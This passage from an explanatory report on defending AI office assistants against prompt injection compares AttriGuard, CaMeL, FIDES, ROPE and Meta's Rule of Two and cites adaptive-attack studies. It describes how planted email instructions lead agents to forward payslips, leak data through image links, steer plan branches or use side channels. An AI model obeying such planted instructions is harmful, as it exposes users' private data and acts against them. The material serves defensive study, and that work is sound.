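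Other tools use a language model to find passages that work as instructions, then delete or rewrite them. They face the same difficulty as classifiers. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of them, PromptArmor, let through a planted instruction worded as company policy.

### Checking what caused an action

He and colleagues conclude that defenders should focus less on what a text looks like and more on why the assistant is attempting an action. Their system, AttriGuard, checks each tool call (a model's request to use a tool, for example to send an email) before the software carries it out.

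Suppose an employee asks her AI assistant to find out when her leave starts and add the date to her calendar. The assistant reads several emails, one of which contains planted instructions, and proposes creating a calendar entry and forwarding her payslips to an outside address. AttriGuard reruns the step with a copy of the emails that keeps the facts but weakens anything that acts as a command. The assistant still proposes the calendar entry, because the employee asked for it. It no longer proposes forwarding the payslips, so AttriGuard blocks that action.

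The rerun could go differently for reasons unrelated to planted instructions, so AttriGuard replays the same history up to the step it is checking. It also makes several copies of the emails with different amounts of editing, because heavy editing might delete the date the leave starts and light editing might leave the command working. Since a model rarely words anything the same way twice, AttriGuard compares what the two actions would do instead of matching their exact text, while still checking for suspicious changes such as a different recipient.

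In tests with four language models on two sets of simulated tasks, AttriGuard stopped every attack in a fixed collection. It reduced the number of completed tasks by about 3% and roughly doubled the assistant's token use, and therefore its running cost. CaMeL, whose design limits what an assistant can do, also stopped every attack, but it reduced the number of completed tasks by about 20% and used about five times as many tokens as an assistant with no defense.

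AttriGuard does not cover cases in which the user leaves a decision entirely to a document's contents. If she tells the assistant to complete the to-do list in a shared file, anyone who can edit the file can add a task, and the assistant has her permission to do it.

It also doesn't cover attacks that need only the text of an answer, such as a planted instruction to misstate the leave policy or to list a change in a supplier's payment details as urgent. It probably wouldn't cover EchoLeak either, because the data got out through the address of an image in Copilot's answer, without a tool call.

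AgentSentry uses a similar rerun but checks across several steps, because an instruction that the assistant read early on may take effect much later. When it finds that an action depended on a suspicious text, it cleans the text and lets the assistant carry on. An employee who asked for ten things therefore doesn't lose all of them because of one bad email.

### What happens when attackers adapt

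Most defences looked strong when their inventors tested them, often against a fixed list of known attacks, but a real attacker will change the attack to get past the defence. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against attacks adapted to them. The defences included marking, training and classifiers, some meant to stop jailbreaks and others meant to stop planted instructions. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of them, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most.

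Nasr and colleagues tested spotlighting on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks. Known attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but attacks adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist planted instructions, the success rate rose from 2% for known attacks to 96% for adapted ones. The researchers also tested four classifiers, and the most resistant one still let through 71% of adapted attacks. They note that these figures can't be used to tell which defence is best, because the tests differed.

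People were better than software at finding weaknesses. More than 500 people took part in an online competition, and they beat the defences in every scenario. On a subset of scenarios where the researchers could compare the two, automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the participants together succeeded every time.

Real attackers may lack some of the advantages assumed in these studies, but they can practise without watching a victim's session. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and let some see a classifier's confidence score after each try. An attacker who can watch a victim's private session is unlikely, according to He and colleagues. However, anyone can buy a subscription to a commercial assistant and practise on their own mailbox, and Cato's researchers used AI agents to refine their attacks on Copilot by trial and error. Such practice should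 reveal a good deal about the product's defences, though not everything about the victim's setup.

He and colleagues tested AttriGuard against adaptive attacks modelled on those of Nasr and colleagues. With Gemini 2.5 as the model, 6.6% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 29.5% to 82% for the other defences tested. That is a large improvement, but AttriGuard's inventors ran the test themselves, and the attacks were automated, so it is unclear how AttriGuard would fare against several hundred determined people. An older defence called MELON also runs the agent a second time and compares its actions. Nasr and colleagues got past it 76% of the time at first, and 95% of the time once the attacker knew how it worked.

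Nasr and colleagues draw a lesson for training from research on image recognition, where models trained on a fixed set of attacks failed against new ones. Models held up better when training kept generating new attacks against them, though only against the kinds of attack it generated. This supports using automated attackers like Google's, which can keep producing new examples as the model improves.

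### Success rates for recent models

OpenAI updated the system card for its GPT-5.6 models on 3 August 2026. In its tests of instructions hidden in content that an agent processes, attacks succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against the Sol version, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. These rates count attempts across OpenAI's test environments, so they don't measure the probability of a breach at a company using the model. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding against Sol at least once in 19 attempts.

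Sol failed on only about 0.05% of direct attacks written by GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker. In a direct attack, the user tries to override higher-priority instructions, so this result is weak evidence of how Sol would handle instructions planted in a stranger's email. The GPT-5.6 models are no longer OpenAI's newest, since the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed on 3 September.

Anthropic's recent system cards describe steady progress. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. On 1 September, it called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on an external benchmark for indirect prompt injection. Mythos is the version of the model without Fable's added safeguards, so the result probably reflects the model itself more than any filters around it. These rankings show improvement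 but not how many attacks still succeed. The older Opus 4.6 figures are more useful to a company choosing an assistant because they specify the setting, the number of attempts and whether safeguards were on. Anthropic has since upgraded both Mythos and Fable (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 9 November 2026).

Google's published figures from 2025 are for much older models. SecurityWeek reports that one adaptive attack in an email scenario succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5. The attacker needs no inside knowledge of the model. A program writes many versions of an instruction, keeps the promising ones and improves them until one works.

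The OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tests used different tasks, attackers and numbers of attempts, so comparing 3.77% for one company's model with 53.6% for another's doesn't show which is safer. A shared test allows a fairer comparison. Gray Swan ran one with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and government institutes in Britain and the United States, and Dziemian (2026) published the results in March. In more than 272,000 attempts, 464 people tried to hijack agents running on 13 leading models without the user noticing, and they succeeded against every model. They averaged nearly 600 attempts each, so the result shows that determined people can hijack agents running on any of these models, but not that a typical attempt will work.

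### Can the flaw be fixed?

David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argues that prompt injection may never be fully fixed the way SQL injection can be, because a language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. Marking, training and detection are attempts to impose one. He therefore prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable" deputy, whose mistakes developers can make rarer and less harmful but can't rule out.

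He therefore advises buyers to distrust any product that claims to stop prompt injection. He advises developers to log failed tool calls, because an attacker will usually need several tries and the early failures may give the attack away. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, he says, a language model may be the wrong tool. He fears a repeat of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, after developers had built databases into many websites without protecting them.

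The AI companies place more emphasis on falling attack success rates and on combining defences. In a post on its layered strategy, Google lists classifiers, model training, security reminders to the model, removal of suspicious links, and requests for the user's confirmation. It argues that these layers force attackers to use methods that take more resources or are easier to detect. In a later post about its office software, Google says this work is continuous, with staff and outside researchers looking for new attacks so the company can improve its defences.

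Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks independently, only 0.1% get through all three. But an instruction that reads like ordinary office business may get past the classifier, the trained model and the user for the same reason, and then the share that gets past all three could be close to 10%. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still worked when they combined several filters. They still consider classifiers worth having, because these are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so some of the best evidence against relying on filters comes from the companies' own staff.

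SecurityWeek notes that Google DeepMind doesn't claim its training will prevent every adaptive attack, and David C recommends marking data as one way to make attacks harder. The two positions differ mainly on how much a low measured rate of successful attacks should reassure a company that wants to connect its mailboxes to a language model.

The companies' case would be stronger if attack success rates stayed near zero when outsiders who knew the defences, both people and programs, made hundreds of attempts on realistic email tasks. The rates would also have to stay low for months after release, as attackers learned about the model. Opus 4.6's result was encouraging in the coding environment but far worse with a graphical interface. David C's case gets stronger each time a defence with a reported rate near zero fails against attacks adapted to it, as most of the 12 did.

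Low attack success rates alone cannot disprove the claim that some risk will remain. Disproving it would take a model whose design prevents retrieved text from ever acting as a command. Until someone builds one, the evidence favours the NCSC's view that developers should plan for some attacks to succeed. The companies' progress still matters a great deal because it reduces the number of successful attacks. If a stranger emails 50,000 employees and their assistants obey the message one time in a thousand, the attack works on 50 people, compared with 25,000 if they obey half the time.

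## Can a system be designed so that planted instructions do little harm?

A model that follows instructions planted in an email can still do only what the software around it allows. Developers who expect some attacks to succeed can limit the assistant's actions with ordinary code, which applies the same rules however the email is worded. The simplest designs remove one part of the lethal trifecta: exposure to untrusted content, access to private data, or the ability to send data out.

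### Removing one part of the trifecta

A company can reduce the assistant's exposure to untrusted content by having it search only mail from colleagues. With this restriction, Copilot would not have retrieved the EchoLeak email. The software has to check each sender's authenticated identity, because a phishing email can look like an internal message, as Barracuda's example did. It also has to catch outside text that a colleague has forwarded. The restriction has little effect on an employee who asks mostly about internal matters, but a recruiter could no longer get a summary of this week's applications.

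The company can also run two separate assistants, one that searches the web and one that reads the mailbox. A hostile page can still mislead the first assistant, but that assistant has no mail to leak. An employee who wants to compare her company's leave policy with the law then has to ask each assistant separately and compare the answers herself. If she pastes a private document into the web assistant to save time, a hostile page could make the assistant leak it.

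A third option is to block the routes by which data can leave. The software can strip outside links and images from answers, and the developer can withhold any tool that sends messages. The employee loses useful links and has to send her own replies. The developer also has to find every such route, and ReLeak got data out through Bing, generated documents and a code interpreter.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns these options into a general rule, based partly on Willison's trifecta. Until models can reliably detect and refuse planted instructions, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session:

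- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate externally

The last property is broader than its counterpart in the trifecta because it covers actions such as deleting a message or paying an invoice, even if no data leaves the system. If a task needs all three properties, a person should at least approve the agent's actions.

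Meta applies the rule to an invented assistant called Email-Bot.

| What the developer restricts | How Email-Bot then works | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs | It reads mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends | Help with everyone else's mail |
| Private data | It runs in a test environment without real data | Help with her actual mailbox |
| External actions | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | Replies to new people without her approval |

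Only the last version resembles the email assistant most people want, so for mail the rule often comes down to human approval.

An agent can also switch from one pair of properties to another during a session. It could look up the law on parental leave, lose its web access, and then open the company's files to make the comparison. It can't safely regain web access in that session, because its context may now hold both a planted instruction and private data. If the employee's next question needs another web search, she has to start a new session.

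Meta suggests that a travel assistant open only web addresses returned by trusted sources, not ones the agent has constructed. This stops the agent from writing a stolen password into an address. The list of sources still matters, because an agent can also reveal data through its choice of existing pages. If an attacker got ten pages onto the list, one for each digit, a planted instruction could make the agent open them in the order of the digits in a six-digit login code.

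### Labelling each piece of data

The Rule of Two treats a whole session alike, so a single outside email counts as an untrustworthy input even if the user's task has nothing to do with it. Information-flow control applies restrictions to individual items instead. The software labels each item with whether its source is trusted and who may read it, then works out labels for anything the assistant makes from those items. In Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, researchers at Microsoft give rules equivalent to these:

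trust(result) = trusted if every input is trusted, otherwise untrusted

readers(result) = the people who may read every input

A summary is only as trusted as its least trusted source, and only people who may read every source may read it. For example, if Ana, Ben and Carl may read one document and Ben, Carl and Dee may read another, only Ben and Carl may read a summary of both.

The software then checks each action against two rules. Under the trust rule, an action with consequences goes ahead only if everything that led to it is trusted. Under the secrecy rule, the assistant may send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

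Suppose only an employee and her colleague Priya may read a salary file. A stranger emails the employee an instruction for the assistant to send the file to the stranger's address. In a separate session, Priya asks for the file by email, and the employee tells the assistant to reply with it attached. The company treats mail from authenticated colleagues as trusted.

| | Sending the file to the stranger | Replying to Priya with the file |
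|---|---|---|
| What led to the action | The stranger's email | The employee's request and Priya's email |
| Trust rule | Blocks it, because the email is untrusted | Allows it |
| Secrecy rule | Blocks it, because the stranger may not read the file | Allows it |

The secrecy rule alone would have kept the file from the stranger, but a planted instruction could still have made the assistant delete mail. The trust rule would have stopped that instruction but, without the secrecy rule, would have let the employee send the file anywhere she chose. With both rules, she can't send the file to an outside auditor until someone adds the auditor to the file's permitted readers.

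The example uses separate sessions because once the model has read the stranger's email, the software can't identify which later outputs the email influenced, so it has to treat all of them as untrusted. If the employee had first asked for a summary of her inbox in the same session, the trust rule would have blocked the reply to Priya too.

Costa and colleagues measured how such rules affect task completion on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated workspace, travel, banking and Slack environments, plus attacks planted in the data. An assistant running on GPT-4o completed 93% of the Slack tasks without any rules and 20% with them. To avoid this drop, a designer has to keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

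### How CaMeL works

Google DeepMind's researchers did this with CaMeL, which they presented in the 2025 paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the design with an example much like this one. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to find a benefits adviser's address in her latest email and send the adviser her leave form. CaMeL turns the request into a short program:

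```
message = latest_email()
address = ask_reader("What is the adviser's address?", message)
send_email(to=address, attachment=leave_form)
```

The process has four steps:

1. A planning model writes the program from the employee's request and a description of the tools. It never sees the email.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the email, stores it as `message`, and tags it with its source and permitted readers.
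3. A second model reads the email and returns an address. This model has no tools, and the planning model doesn't see its answer. The interpreter stores the answer as `address`, with tags carried over from the email.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter runs a policy for the email tool. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes such a policy as a Python function that examines the requested action, its inputs and their tags, then allows or denies the action.

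An instruction in the email to forward the employee's payslips may mislead the second model, but that model has no tool to carry it out, and the program has no line that opens the payslips. The attacker can at most make the second model return the wrong address. Willison proposed a similar pair of models in 2023, but without the tags, so his design would have sent the leave form to the attacker. In CaMeL, the tags show that the address came from an untrusted email, and the policy can refuse to send the form or ask the employee first.

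The design also improves privacy. The company that supplies the planning model sees the request but not the email, and the second model can be small enough to run on the employee's own computer.

### What CaMeL costs

In published tests on AgentDojo, CaMeL stops nearly all attacks, but the share of ordinary tasks it completes varies widely, evidently because the set-ups differ. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, quote a completion rate of 67%. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a rerun with an adapted version in which none of 629 attacks succeeded but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks (30%). The paper's own system completed 59, though CaMeL had the lowest attack success rate in the comparison.

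*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence on newer models. It adapts AgentDojo for teams in which one agent passes parts of a task to several specialists, and gives each agent its own copy of CaMeL. It uses no policies, so the results show only the effect of separating the plan from the data.

| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
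|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL seems to add little protection for the newest models, but the tests used fixed attacks, which many defences can stop until an attacker adapts. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution against treating GPT-5.5's score of zero as evidence of general resistance. CaMeL's advantage is that an attacker can't reword an email to add a line to a program the planning model has already written.

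On AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step tasks in managing industrial equipment, CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average. The drop was 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the two strongest models, so the drop will probably keep shrinking as models get better at planning. Developers also have to document the format of every tool's output, because the planning model writes code to handle results it hasn't seen.

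CaMeL is also slower and uses more tokens. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL with GPT-4o used 2.82 times the input tokens and 2.73 times the output tokens of an undefended assistant on the median AgentDojo task. When He and colleagues tested AttriGuard, they found that CaMeL used about five times as many tokens. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defences that only add a prompt or a filter.

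### FIDES

Costa and colleagues built FIDES to keep more of an ordinary assistant's flexibility. The planning model works one step at a time and receives any result that wouldn't lower the trust level of its context. The software replaces other results with named placeholders. For example, the model might receive an email's date but only a placeholder for its body, and it can pass that placeholder to another tool without reading the body.

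If the model needs information about the hidden text, it can query an isolated model that has no tools. It can also read the text directly, but its context then becomes untrusted and the rules restrict what it may do next.

On AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary assistant. With its rules switched off, FIDES cut that number to 21 by hiding text, and switching the rules on stopped the rest. AgentDojo's automatic scoring still counted three successes with the rules on, but the researchers inspected them and judged that none was real.

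The table shows the share of ordinary tasks that each design completed with GPT-4o when there was no attack.

| Design | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Rules, but no hidden text | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES completed an average of 50% of tasks across the four environments, compared with 42% for rules alone and 84% for no defence. It did worse than rules alone on travel tasks because the rules already allowed many travel tools to use untrusted data, and GPT-4o often mishandled the placeholders. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's travel score rose from 41% to 68%.

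Step-by-step planning can use a lot of tokens. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted both designs for agents that operate a computer through its screen. It reported a token overhead of 1.88 times an undefended agent's use for the CaMeL version and 29.6 times for the FIDES version, which sends the planning model the full history at every step. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that they hadn't optimised FIDES for efficiency.

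### ROPE

A newer design lets the model read everything and choose its own steps, but restricts the values it may use in risky actions. Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) observe in *ROPE* that ordinary security systems can already establish where content came from and whether anyone has tampered with it, for example by authenticating an email's sender. ROPE uses this information to check the source of risky values, such as an email address or an account number.

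Before the assistant is deployed, developers list every tool that can change or send something, and which of its inputs could cause harm. For each task, a model called the router reads the user's request, but none of the retrieved text, and selects the permitted sources for each of those inputs. These sources can be the request itself, an authenticated sender the user named, or protected records such as the user's past payments. When the assistant tries to use a listed tool, ordinary code checks that each of those inputs appears in one of its permitted sources.

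In one test, the user says Lily has emailed a link to a shared document, and asks the assistant to download the document, summarise it and email the summary to Lily. The router identifies Lily as a source, so the assistant may use the address on her authenticated email. An attacker can claim to be Lily in a message but can't send it from her verified address. A competing defence that fixed its plan in advance guessed Lily's address incorrectly.

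Ma and colleagues tested ROPE on AgentDyn, a harder benchmark of 60 tasks that often require the agent to change its plan as it learns more. With GPT-4o-mini, ROPE completed 36.7% of ordinary tasks, and 0.3% of attacks succeeded. An undefended assistant completed 46.7%, but 49.6% of attacks on it succeeded. DRIFT, the next-best system among those that kept attack success low, completed 18.3% of tasks, and CaMeL completed none. Attacks that a program had optimised against ROPE succeeded hardly more often than the fixed ones.

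ROPE needs one extra model call per task, and its checks don't use a model. But its best results depended on a strong router, Claude Opus 4.8. With three cheaper routers, the assistant completed only 20% to 23.3% of the tasks, and attacks succeeded 1.6% to 5.8% of the time. When these routers were forbidden to loosen the default rules, no attacks succeeded, but the assistant completed only 15% to 18.3% of the tasks.

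These results allow only a rough comparison of the three systems, since the tests and models differed.

| System | Test | Attack success | Ordinary tasks completed | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | AgentDojo, adapted rerun | 0% | 30% | Nearly three times the tokens in a separate test |
| FIDES | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 0% | 50% | Extra calls to an isolated model |
| ROPE | AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | 0.3% | 37% | One router call per task |

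The assistant completed about 79% as many tasks with ROPE as it did undefended, and about 60% as many with FIDES. However, ROPE's guarantee is narrower. It controls who receives a message but usually not what the message says, so it has no equivalent of the secrecy rule to stop the assistant from quoting a salary to a colleague who shouldn't see it.

### When the next step depends on an email

When an employee asks the assistant to follow the instructions in John's email, the right steps depend on what John wrote. CaMeL's planning model hasn't read the email, so it can't write a program for those steps. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most of CaMeL's failures on ordinary tasks came from committing to a plan too early. According to Costa and colleagues, the right actions depend on retrieved contents in only 5% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks but in about 43% of its Slack and banking tasks.

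A plan can branch, for example by adding a meeting to the calendar only if the email proposes one. Whoever wrote the email then influences which branch runs, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call "branch steering". This does little harm with a calendar, but it could be costly if the plan is to update a supplier's bank details whenever an email confirms them. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* tested a version of this attack with advertisements that imitated cookie notices, and some of the advertisements got past the paper's added checks.

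FIDES can limit how much the planning model learns. For example, the isolated model answers only yes or no when asked whether an email proposes a meeting. That gives the attacker one bit of influence, while a choice among eight listed actions would give three. One bit is too little to carry an instruction, but a false "yes" can still put a fake meeting in the calendar. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo tests, so they didn't measure how well it works.

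ROPE can follow John's email if the user names him, but it can't tell a genuine value from a planted one when both would come from the same unprotected text. In one test, the user asked the assistant to download an electricity bill and pay it according to the instructions inside. The supplier's account number appeared only in the bill, so ROPE blocked the payment even though there was no attack. A protected record of the account number would have allowed the payment, but someone has to create that record before the first bill arrives.

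Teams of agents add another weakness. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a team of agents to summarise job applications from a database and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. They had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent never showed the planted instruction to its own planning model, but it pasted the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent's planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user and added a step that emailed the data out.

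Some attacks succeeded even though every agent in the team was running CaMeL correctly. After the researchers made agents pass instructions and data separately, with the tags attached, no attack succeeded. The change lowered the share of tasks completed on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 percentage points, or by 0.85 points with the two strongest models.

### False answers that break no rule

Labels control an assistant's actions, but an attacker may only need it to give a misleading answer, as in Barracuda's example of the invoice email and the supplier's payment details. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an email could make FIDES return an empty summary, and Meta lists misinformation among the problems that the Rule of Two doesn't solve.

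Ma and colleagues classified all 51 fixed attacks that succeeded against ROPE across their tests. In 23, the assistant recommended a hotel that the attacker was promoting. In another 21, the recipient was legitimate but the message contained something harmful, such as a phishing link sent to a colleague. In the remaining seven, the user had let a sensitive value depend entirely on text that an attacker could write.

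Tallam and Miller propose scanning answers for suspicious links and commands before the user sees them, but this brings back the weaknesses of a classifier. The software already tracks which answers draw on untrusted text, so it could use the labels in a simpler way, for example by marking a sentence about new bank details as coming from an outside email. The employee would then know to telephone the supplier.

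### When the labels are wrong

The rules protect data only if the labels are right, and someone has to decide what counts as trusted. A colleague's document may contain a paragraph from a stranger's web page. If the software labels the whole file as trusted, the planning model reads the stranger's text. If it labels every file that might contain such text as untrusted, the assistant can do little with the shared drive.

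Secrecy labels copied from existing permissions can repeat any mistakes in them. If the manager's leave spreadsheet is open to the whole company, its label will let the assistant send it to any colleague. Costa and colleagues treated an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, although people may have shared it more widely. They mention that a system could upgrade a document to trusted after a classifier has checked it, but they warn against relying too heavily on such judgements, and EchoLeak's email would have passed that kind of check.

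The researchers also had an advantage over a company because they knew which fields in AgentDojo the benchmark's attacks used. They labelled all of those fields as untrusted, so no attack could arrive through a field they had wrongly trusted. Their result shows that the rules work when the labels are right, but not how often a company would get them right.

Policies need upkeep too. CaMeL has a separate policy for each tool, and Tallam and Miller warn that a large organisation with hundreds of services could end up with duplicated and inconsistent policies. They recommend writing common rules once, such as a ban on sharing files outside the company, and reusing them for every tool.

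### Side channels

Private data can also leak through an assistant's behaviour, without appearing in any message. Suppose a program opens a public web page once for each day of leave an employee has taken. The page's owner can learn the number of days by counting the requests. Tallam and Miller describe similar leaks through how long a task takes and through errors that occur only when a secret meets some condition.

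FIDES doesn't try to prevent all of these. Costa and colleagues explain that full protection would essentially mean forbidding any action outsiders can observe once the assistant has read something secret, which would rule out much of what people want from the assistant. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), Peters-Gill and colleagues report two further gaps in CaMeL: the interpreter can leave a value marked as trusted when the value depends on an untrusted condition, and repeated attempts after a refusal can reveal information.

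Leaks through side channels are usually slow. An attacker who learns one bit at a time needs about 20 observations for a six-digit code but many thousands for a page of text. The attacker also can't add loops to CaMeL's program, so the planning model must already have written one whose length depends on private data. For most companies, side channels are probably a smaller risk than wrong labels, though developers should still limit such loops.

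### Users who approve everything

Most of these designs ask the user when the software can't decide. If the benefits adviser's address is new, for example, CaMeL can show it to the employee and ask whether to send the form. This works only if she checks the address. In 2023, Willison expected that people would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible, and the CaMeL paper lists user fatigue among the system's limitations.

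People are more likely to read approval prompts when they see fewer of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant takes 60 actions each working day and asks an employee to approve every one. She sees 1,200 prompts in four weeks, perhaps one of which comes from an attack. If labels let the software approve all but two actions a day, she sees 40. It also helps if each prompt explains the problem, such as "this address came from an email sent by someone outside the company".

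Tallam and Miller suggest sorting actions by risk. The assistant could read a calendar after a basic check, ask for a quick confirmation before moving a file on the basis of untrusted data, and require stronger approval for a bank transfer or an outgoing email. They haven't shown how well this would work with CaMeL. Sorting by risk would reduce the number of prompts, but someone who sends dozens of emails a day would still have to go through the stronger approval for each one.

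### What products use

By late 2026 many products used the simpler restrictions, such as Copilot's filters for links and images, Google's confirmation requests and Claude Desktop's approval prompts. Meta wrote in October 2025 that it still preferred to satisfy the Rule of Two with conventional software restrictions and human approval.

Vendors' advice was also moving beyond which services an agent can log in to. OpenAI's August 2026 guide, *Agent security in the enterprise*, warns that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions an agent may take. It advises security teams to verify whom an agent is acting for and to keep its tasks within permitted bounds.

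Full information-flow control was further from everyday use. CaMeL, FIDES and ROPE began as research systems, and their published results come from benchmarks rather than companies' mailboxes. Microsoft's researchers published FIDES in May 2025, but ReLeak still got private data out of Copilot in the summer of 2026. Copilot evidently had no secrecy rule covering every way data could leave, since such a rule should have blocked all three of ReLeak's routes.

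One obstacle is obtaining the labels. Ma and colleagues note that mail services and other platforms already hold much of the necessary information, such as which senders are verified and who owns each record, but that coverage is uneven. The software also has to keep that information attached to each piece of text until the assistant acts on it.
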